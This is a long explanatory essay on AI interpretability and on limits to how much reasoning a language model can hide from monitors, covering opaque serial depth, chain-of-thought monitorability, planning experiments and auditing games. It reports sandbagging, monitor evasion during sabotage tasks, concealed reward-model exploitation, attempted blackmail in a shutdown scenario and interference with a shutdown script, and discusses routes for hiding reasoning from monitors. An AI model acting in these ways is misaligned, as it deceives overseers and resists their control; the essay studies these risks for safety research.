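Surveying every neuron in a model is now feasible. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when the output of each of its 442,368 neurons was added to the model, once in each direction. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus in one case. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled every reply.

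The project also shows that a complete catalogue can still cover very little. Every label comes from one question, and the makers warn that a neuron may act differently on other prompts. No human has checked the labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the makers changed only how they batched them. Still, 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared when the makers repeated the test.

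Errors matter more as catalogues of neurons grow. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If Cammarata's estimate is right, between 65,000 and 130,000 of those poles have no explanation yet. The estimate still needs an independent check, and inneratom-ai plans to test it with a labelling study.

Labels also don't explain how neurons work together, which is the old objection about logic gates. Testing every pair of neurons is infeasible, but agents can focus on tracing the connections that matter on a given prompt. Arora and colleagues' method already estimates how strongly one neuron affects another, and an agent could combine those estimates with the labels to write a readable summary. Researchers could then test the summary by using it to predict what happens when they switch off some of the neurons.

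That would make it much more practical to explain a single forward pass, even one that uses hundreds of thousands of neurons. Ruling out a behaviour on every possible input is harder, because agents learn what neurons do from the text they examine. If that text never mentioned tornadoes, an agent could describe the Colorado neuron correctly in every case it had seen and still miss its other mode.

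## Limits on how much step-by-step reasoning a model can hide

Surveys of neurons can't rule out hidden planning, because they cover only the neurons and texts that someone has examined. A limit set by the model's architecture would also apply to the neurons and texts that no one has examined.

### Four premises

The argument that a transformer can't do much planning in secret has four premises:

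1. Dangerous planning takes many successive steps.
2. One forward pass has room for only a few.
3. Longer reasoning must therefore pass through the text the model writes.
4. People or monitoring software can read that text and recognise the plan.

The claims about the forward pass and the need for text are mathematical. Only written tokens carry results back to the bottom layer, so anyone who knows the model's design can calculate a limit on how many operations it can perform in sequence between two tokens. But whether that limit counts as "few" depends on how many steps a dangerous plan takes.

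That is mostly an empirical question, although theory gives some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 1987 work on Markov decision processes, problems that require choosing a series of actions with partly random results. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no circuit of reasonable size can solve all such problems in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This result concerns the hardest cases as problem size grows, so it doesn't establish how many steps a model would need to plan one particular act of sabotage.

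Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argue from examples instead in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They think a lot of serial thought is needed for some of the most worrying tasks, such as secretly running copies of a model inside the company that built it, or behaving well in training to gain power later. A model might consider many strategies in parallel, but it would probably have to develop and revise one of them. They accept that a model could do some harmful things without much serial thought.

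Whether anyone can read the plan in the text is also an empirical question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring what models write as they reason, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and that the ability to do it may be easily lost. In theory, a transformer could hide a second line of reasoning in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor would detect it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to do this would eventually work.

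### Opaque serial depth

To measure how much hidden reasoning a design allows, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use circuit depth, a measure from computer science. They chose it over counting layers because researchers can disagree about what a layer is. A circuit here is a network of simple operations, called gates, and not the part of a trained model that interpretability researchers look for. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

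The same function can have both deep and shallow circuits. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes three, because eight numbers become four, then two, then one. Even the carries in column addition, which look unavoidably serial, have a shortcut. Known circuits add two long numbers in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of their length. The depth of a network with function *f* is therefore the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes *f*:

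Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*))

The definition needs a cap on the size of *C*. Without one, a circuit could list the correct output for every possible input, and looking up an entry takes few steps however many steps it took to compute the list. For an input of 100 bits, the list would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's number of parameters, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. This excludes lists that double in length with every extra bit of input.

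Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points in the computation that researchers mark as readable by people. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does 10,000 forward passes one after another, but its opaque serial depth is only the depth of the deepest single pass.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably infeasible. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own arithmetic is such a circuit.

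### A network with a depth of 9

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, every neuron multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and applies the ReLU (one step). All four neurons do this in parallel, so the layer adds 2.
- In the second hidden layer, every neuron multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies the ReLU (one step). This adds 4.
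- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds the results in pairs (two steps). This adds 3.

The bound on depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take ten steps instead of two, and the bound would be 2 + 12 + 11 = 25. Multiplying the number of neurons by 256 therefore less than triples the bound. Adding a third hidden layer of just four neurons would raise the original bound from 9 to 13. So extra heuristics in the same layers add little room for long chains of reasoning.

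### Bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. *T* is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Bound at the longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text raises the logarithm of *T* by 1, which adds only 8 steps to the bound for the smaller model (1B) and 20 to the bound for the larger one. Lengthening the text from 1,024 tokens to the 1B model's maximum of 32,768 raises its bound from 4,450 to 4,490 steps, an increase of less than 1%.

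The 8 comes from attention. Only four of the 1B model's 26 layers attend to the whole text, while the others attend to a window of 512 tokens. Each of the four must add up *T* numbers twice, once to work out how much attention each token gets and once to combine the information. Adding in pairs takes log₂ *T* steps each time, so the eight sums take 8 log₂ *T* steps.

The 4,490 steps in the bound are single arithmetic operations, about 170 per layer. Most of them go into adding up long lists of numbers, so the bound doesn't mean that the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning.

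### Recurrence and reasoning without tokens

How much reasoning a model can hide depends heavily on its design. In a recurrent network, each token's hidden state feeds into the next token's, so a chain of operations can run through the whole text without becoming readable. Other designs send the last layer's activations straight back to the first layer instead of choosing a token. If nobody can read those activations, each step lengthens the hidden chain by a full pass through the network.

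Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive how fast the bound grows for each design. *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of values in an activation, and *K* the number of hidden reasoning steps. The last column gives each formula's value for a model with *L* = 50, *D* = 4,096, *T* = 65,536 and *K* = 10,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
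|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,400 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 787,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states | *L* *K* (log *T* + log *D*) | 14,000,000 |

If a model has a permanent memory of activations that people can't read, it can hide any amount of step-by-step reasoning, because it can repeatedly read an item from that memory, work on it and write it back.

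Not all recurrence adds this much depth. The recurrent model Mamba usually passes a hidden state from token to token, but a parallel calculation only moderately deeper than a transformer's can produce the same result. Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as a moderate increase in depth, because depth refers to the shallowest circuit that can compute the result, however the model is run.

The evidence on how the depth of mixture-of-experts models compares with that of dense models is mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote an automatic calculator and used it to find a depth of 4,096 for one mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, which probably explains much of the difference. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues,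 2026) used the same calculator on the newer Gemma 4 family and found a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger dense model.

### Redwood's test for readable text

Opaque serial depth depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. Sheffield and colleagues propose a more specific test. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

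- Training first taught the model to produce material that people understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The model's outputs there are still limited to tokens that got their meanings from that training, with no invented symbols or lists of activations.
- Nobody has since modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example as a code for its own activations.

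Developers can apply this test before training a model, using only its design and the training plan, but it doesn't account for much of what happens to the text later. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable. The test therefore supports the claim that long reasoning must pass through tokens, but doesn't show that a monitor will understand them.

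The definition also lets a gate perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, and limits circuits to 10²⁶ gates rather than to polynomial size. Under these rules, Sheffield and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. The earlier bounds for the same model were 4,490, calculated by hand, and 5,728, from the automatic calculator, so a figure means little unless the method is also given. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

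For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* values per activation and a text of *S* tokens, their definition gives roughly

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 values per activation and about a million tokens of context has a depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the activations to 16,384 values adds 240, while doubling the number of layers adds 5,340.

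Sheffield and colleagues found that opaque depth has grown slowly in open models and doesn't exceed 17,000 in any that reason in text. It has risen with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep using it in the usual way, opaque depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Developers have mostly given models more serial computation by letting them write longer chains of thought, which doesn't raise opaque depth.

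DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an outlier that shows how poorly depth can track what a model computes. In each of its 61 layers, it runs two rounds of repeated rescaling on a table of 16 numbers. Each round takes 100 steps, so the rescaling adds 12,200 steps to the model's depth. The rescaling has no learned parameters, so it can't be where the model plans anything. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting high score a flaw in their definition.

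### DiffusionGemma

The choice of readable points matters most for DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens to which it assigns high probability. People can read the tokens, but not the blends directly.

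Engels and colleagues calculated the depth under both assumptions. If people can't read the blends passed between revisions, all 48 revisions form one opaque computation with a bound of 608,016. This is 28.6 times the 21,235 of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If people can read the blends, each revision counts separately and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the larger bound to about a third.

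To test which assumption is better, the researchers removed most of the information from the blends, keeping only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall. The researchers then compared these tokens with the model's final answers to 800 real user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled one in the final answer at the same position or within ten places of it. So the model seems to pass on mostly guesses about its answer, which people can read.

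Some reasoning still disappears from the final text. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it. A monitor that saw only the final text would miss the 3. Even reading every intermediate state may not be enough. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a block changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", and a reader can see that the model changed its guess but can't see why.

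Under Redwood's test, DiffusionGemma has a high opaque depth because the blends are not tokens from its original training. Engels and colleagues reach the lower figure because their experiments suggest that people can interpret the blends anyway. Both positions are reasonable. Developers can apply Redwood's test in advance, but it will sometimes reject a readable model. The experiments' results apply only to the model tested, and Engels and colleagues warn that a future model trained differently, for example with much more reinforcement learning, might have far less readable states.

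### Short plans and stored plans

If a plan needs more successive operations than the upper bound allows, the model can't work it out in one pass. Ruling out a dangerous plan this way also requires knowing the minimum number of successive operations it needs, and neither Brown-Cohen and colleagues nor Sheffield and colleagues give that number.

A few thousand operations may be plenty for a model to make a harmful choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku can go from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single pass. Following a rule to insert a vulnerability when the year is 2024 takes even less computation. A model also wouldn't have to finish a long plan in one pass. It might only need to choose an action that lets it continue unmonitored, such as writing notes to a file that nobody checks.

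Models can also learn to use the same depth better. Some researchers have trained models to do several steps in one pass instead of writing them out, as they did before. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, this leaves the bound unchanged, although less of the reasoning now appears in the text. Ordinary progress may have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text.

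A wide, shallow network can also store plans that it could not work out in one pass. A chess player who has memorised an opening can play ten good moves without calculating them, because other people have already done so. Training could likewise work out plans for a model over an enormous number of successive updates, none of which are included in its opaque serial depth. The size cap rules out a table of responses to every possible input, but not a large collection of responses to common situations. Sheffield and colleagues raise a related concern that a shallow model trained on a deeper model's outputs might acquire skills it would not have discovered alone, including how to hide messages in its text.

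Stored plans work only in situations similar to those the model has prepared for. An unfamiliar monitoring system would probably require new planning, which the depth limit constrains. But a model with more heuristics has room for more stored responses, and the more situations these cover, the less often it needs to plan. The width that makes a full explanation impractical therefore also weakens the case against hidden plans, even though it adds little depth.

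### Designs that could remove the limit

All of this assumes that developers keep using transformers that reason in text, but looped transformers give them a reason to stop. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which can give the performance of a larger model for less computation. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that OpenAI had used this method in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers there replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

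If that is right, Astra's depth is still close to the ordinary range, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. But Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. At the growth rate they project for ordinary transformers, depth would take three to four years to double.

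Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Once a company has a looped model, it can easily add depth by running more loops. Even a limit on loops per token may not keep the opaque chain of reasoning short. Models save intermediate results from earlier tokens and reuse them for later ones, and in one proposed version the early loops for a new token can read what the late loops saved for the previous token. Sheffield and colleagues explain that the opaque chain can then grow with every token, as in a recurrent network, even though each token gets only a few loops.

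Reasoning entirely in hidden states would be a much larger change. A model that took 1,000 such steps would have 1,000 times the opaque depth of one forward pass, and its depth would give us almost no reason to think its hidden reasoning was limited. Outsiders can't calculate opaque depth for a secret design, so Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. The proposal also covers communication between copies of a model, which depth alone can miss. If many deep models exchanged activations instead of text, the amount of unreadable computation could grow enormously even if the longest chain of unreadable steps stayed the same length.

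## Experiments that look for hidden planning

A model that can take only a limited number of successive steps may still plan within them. Researchers have therefore looked for plans inside models directly, starting with tasks where they could guess what a plan would look like.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku starts looking for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a couplet's second line. The experiment was meant to show that the model writes the line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

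In one example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation using their readable substitute for the model's MLPs. Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the new line ended in "green" and still made sense, though it no longer rhymed.

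So the model writes towards an ending it has already chosen. The experiments reveal less about how it finds words that lead to that ending. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call this evidence qualitative and propose much simpler tests, which they apply to rhymes and question answering.

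Planning a rhyme is fairly simple because the model only has to reach one word at the end of a short line, and nothing reacts to what it writes along the way. A plan to evade a monitor would also have to account for what the monitor does.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine with a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network uses information about later moves when it chooses the next one in a single forward pass. They used tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without looking ahead.

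"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports three kinds of evidence that the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero plans ahead. Changing the network's activity on the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe, which is a small model trained to read information from the network's activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. A probe can pick up information that a network holds but never uses, so the first result is stronger evidence of planning than the probe's accuracy.

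*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. These studies identify where the network represents future moves and some of the parts that carry them, but they don't recover a procedure that someone could follow to predict Leela's move in a new position.

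Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not determine which move the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the right move partway through its layers but doesn't play it. The look-ahead still worked, but learned preferences about moves overrode it.

Researchers have recovered more of the mechanism in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a recurrent network, which can keep working on a plan from one move to the next. The researchers found a representation of the plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and showed that it affects those actions. The plan becomes longer and better over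 the first few steps. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, a behaviour that training rewarded and that gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) partly explains how the plan forms. Groups of units record the direction of the planned move on each square, and learned filters extend the path to neighbouring squares. When paths conflict, the network keeps the one with stronger activity. This is a real planning algorithm, though the network applies it through many small local rules.

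In both games, the researchers knew each puzzle's solution, so they knew which squares to examine. Nobody has a similar answer key for a language model that might be planning sabotage.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

If a search finds no plan, this is evidence that there isn't one only to the extent that the search would have found one. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a model hides a plan, and *d* the probability that the search would detect it. If the search never gives false alarms, then

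P(plan | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 10%. A search that finds nothing reduces the probability to about 1.1% if it detects 90% of plans (*d* = 0.9), 5.3% if it detects half, and 9.1% if it detects 10%. Researchers therefore need to estimate *d*, which they can do by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to believe that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to write answers that exploited these biases and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth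 team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed.

The game shows that an audit can find a hidden objective, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. If teams with full access had a 50% chance of success, all three would still succeed one time in eight. The teams also knew there was something to find, and could look for traces of it in the training data. An objective that nobody intended might not leave traces that are so easy to find. The teams also didn't have to find a plan, since a model can have a hidden objective without working out many steps towards it.

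### Solving problems without writing anything down

Another approach is to measure how much a model can work out without a chain of thought, whatever mechanism it uses. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) tested this on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems when it had to answer immediately. Adding meaningless filler tokens to the prompt raised this to 51%.

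The filler contains no information about the problem and adds almost nothing to the model's serial depth, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Reading the filler gives a monitor no information about this extra computation.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues) extends this research to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks. The paper estimates how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. A model's time horizon is the human time at which it answers half the questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. GPT-5.5's time horizon is about three minutes. For questions of similar difficulty, o3-mini needs about 1,500 tokens of written reasoning.

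The horizon has doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Opaque serial depth has grown much more slowly in open models, so most of the increase probably comes from models using the available steps better or knowing more. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall as well as reasoning.

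The human times are also uncertain because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated them for some benchmarks. Using only measured times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but widens the interval to between 166 and 1,883 days. An average can also hide odd weaknesses. One reader of the study reported that GPT-5.5, without a chain of thought, can't reliably count down while replacing multiples of 7 with another word.

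Ward and colleagues think that reasoning that would take a human three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little for complex, long-term planning to gain power. Their figure is a lower bound, because models might do better with other prompts or hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It measures what a model could do unseen and doesn't show that any model hides a plan.

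### Less revealing text from newer models

A model's written reasoning may leave out the information needed to monitor it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

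The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", so the drop is not limited to very short answers. OpenAI attributes little or none of the drop to Astra's looped layers.

These results don't show that Astra makes long plans internally. A model can leave a motive out of its text because it could act on the motive without writing out steps, or because it controls what it writes. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed in unrelated text, and takes this as a sign that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra also violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But if the text reveals less about a model's reasoning, researchers have more reason to look inside the model.

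Anthropic looked for links between Claude Mythos 5.2's recognition of tests and its behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal readouts connect the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

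cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to say how much less a good result in the audit should count.

### A small workspace for reasoning

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) suggests where to look for unwritten reasoning. It draws on a theory from neuroscience that the brain has many specialised processes running in parallel and a small shared store, the global workspace, that all of them can read. The researchers found something similar in Claude models, working mostly with Sonnet 4.5.

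Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates a model's internal activity into words that the activity makes the model more likely to write, either now or later:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

Here *h* is the residual stream at one layer and position. The matrix *J* records how small changes at that layer affect the final layer at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Norm rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out what the activity tends to make the model say, whatever the current prompt. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few such words can describe.

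In one experiment, the researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens although the model never wrote it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

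The lens also shows a longer chain. When Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reaches the top of the readout first, then 42, then 49 in the last layers. Further interventions confirmed the order. As in the chain from Dallas to Austin, each result feeds into the next within a single forward pass, though each step could still use a bag of heuristics.

The workspace also holds plans. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ends that line with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changes the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also determines the word before it. This experiment found a planned rhyme without using a trained substitute for the MLPs.

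Most of the model's activity lies outside this space. Typically about 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in activity beyond what random directions would explain. But reasoning depends heavily on them. In a test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers separated each hidden concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, and swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time. When they swapped the outside part but kept the concept in the J-space fixed, that rate fell to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space.

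The researchers then suppressed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy fell to near zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. The written steps seem to take over part of the workspace's function.

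### A smaller target for monitors

If flexible reasoning has to pass through about 25 concepts at a time, a monitor has much less to read than if it had to cover every neuron. The lens also takes little compute, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer.

The lens has already revealed reasoning that models did not write down. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", and also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers suppressed the directions related to recognising a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, though in most of the other trials it still refused on ethical grounds. This is the kind of estimate that cheema wants for Mythos 5.2.

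The lens also passed a test on the model from the auditing game, which was known to have a hidden objective. It showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older tool, showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model, so someone using only that tool might have been falsely reassured.

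However, the lens lists concepts without showing how the model relates them to one another, so finding a word is easier than interpreting it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared when Opus 4.5 correctly recognised fabricated search results. They also appeared when a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks began to answer an ordinary request for code. A monitor that looked for these words would flag both the model that had detected deception and the one disposed to deceive.

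The lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readouts. More fundamentally, well-practised behaviour can bypass the workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right place, but no number appears in the lens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties doesn't move the line break. If the user asks how long the line is, the number appears and the same replacement changes the answer.

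A harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might work like the line breaks. For this reason, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the workspace, or that monitoring the workspace would be sufficient. Researchers have less of the model to search when they are looking for reasoning that it has to work out afresh, but a plan it has already learned could still be anywhere in the model.

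### Coherent behaviour without a planner

There may also be no planner. Many heuristics can push behaviour towards the same outcome without any part of the model representing that outcome. Suppose training has rewarded a model for keeping its access to files, leaving embarrassing details out of reports, and finishing tasks despite interruptions. It could learn a separate rule for each. Together, these rules might make the model hard to oversee or shut down, although it never represented either outcome. Training would have coordinated the rules by reinforcing the behaviours that earned reward.

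The Sokoban network shows that a network can plan without a central planner. Its plan spreads from square to square through local filters, so a researcher who examined one filter would see only a rule about neighbouring squares. The network does still contain a path that researchers can read, whereas a set of separate heuristics might not contain one.

Separate habits, like stored plans, should fail in unfamiliar situations, and researchers can test whether they do. The model in the auditing game exploited biases that it had read about but never practised exploiting, which is hard to explain if it had learned a separate habit for each bias.

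*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) approaches the question through behaviour. Researchers gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into bias, meaning errors that recur in the same direction, and variance, meaning errors that differ from one attempt to the next. They then defined

incoherence = error from variance / (error from bias + error from variance)

Incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and near 1 for a model whose wrong answers scatter around the right one. Across the tasks and leading models tested, errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

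This is evidence against the idea that a model pursues one wrong goal consistently through a long task. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because a model could make scattered mistakes on almost everything and still act consistently in the few situations that matter. The measure also can't distinguish a goal from a habit, because either can produce the same error every time.

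## How interpretability groups changed their goals

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled computer program back into source code that people can read. In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, they hoped this would explain current safety problems and perhaps help anticipate those of future models. Two of the best-known groups have since stopped treating a complete account as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, and Anthropic's team a similar one on 3 December 2026. Only some of their reasons concern how messy a model's computation is.

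### Google DeepMind's change of plan

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had lost faith in fully understanding models some months earlier. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him saying the idea "hasn't really panned out". He blamed "all kinds of complexities and messiness", and saw no realistic way to understand enough of it to give the robust guarantees some people want. His view is close to the discouraging conclusion from the heuristics finding, and it fits his expectation that models contain a long tail of odd rules and special cases.

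Limited time was also a factor. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises Nanda's view as that the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. Nanda used to think interpretability had a low chance of being extremely important, and now thinks it has a high chance of being moderately important.

The team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of human-level AI, try the simplest method first, and measure their progress on a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. Before using a proxy task, they check that success on it would convince them they had made progress on the real problem.

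The announcement attributes the change partly to rapid progress in AI, which had created new problems and opportunities, and partly to the field's record. That record suggested that useful results came from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far off. The team now considers its strongest argument to be that the new approach seems to have more impact. That argument would hold even if networks were neatly organized, as long as explaining them completely took many years. The team does not rule out that the ambitious goal could succeed with more time, and does not want everyone to stop pursuing it.

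Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of the field, thanked Nanda in the comments for openly changing course and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. The announcement only partly supports him, because the team agrees that complete explanations can't be achieved for now but still expects people with interpretability skills to contribute a lot to safety.

Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model writes and change its prompt, without looking at its internals. Nanda's team investigated a model that had been given ten maths problems to solve. It sometimes interfered with a script that was about to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Nanda worried that this might be a sign of real self-preservation. A colleague read the model's chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about its instructions, because it could not finish the problems if it was shut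 down. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than the task, the resistance fell to zero. The model complied even when the prompt said that its operators would delete and replace it. Nanda called the result slightly embarrassing for the more elaborate techniques.

### What sparse autoencoders failed to improve

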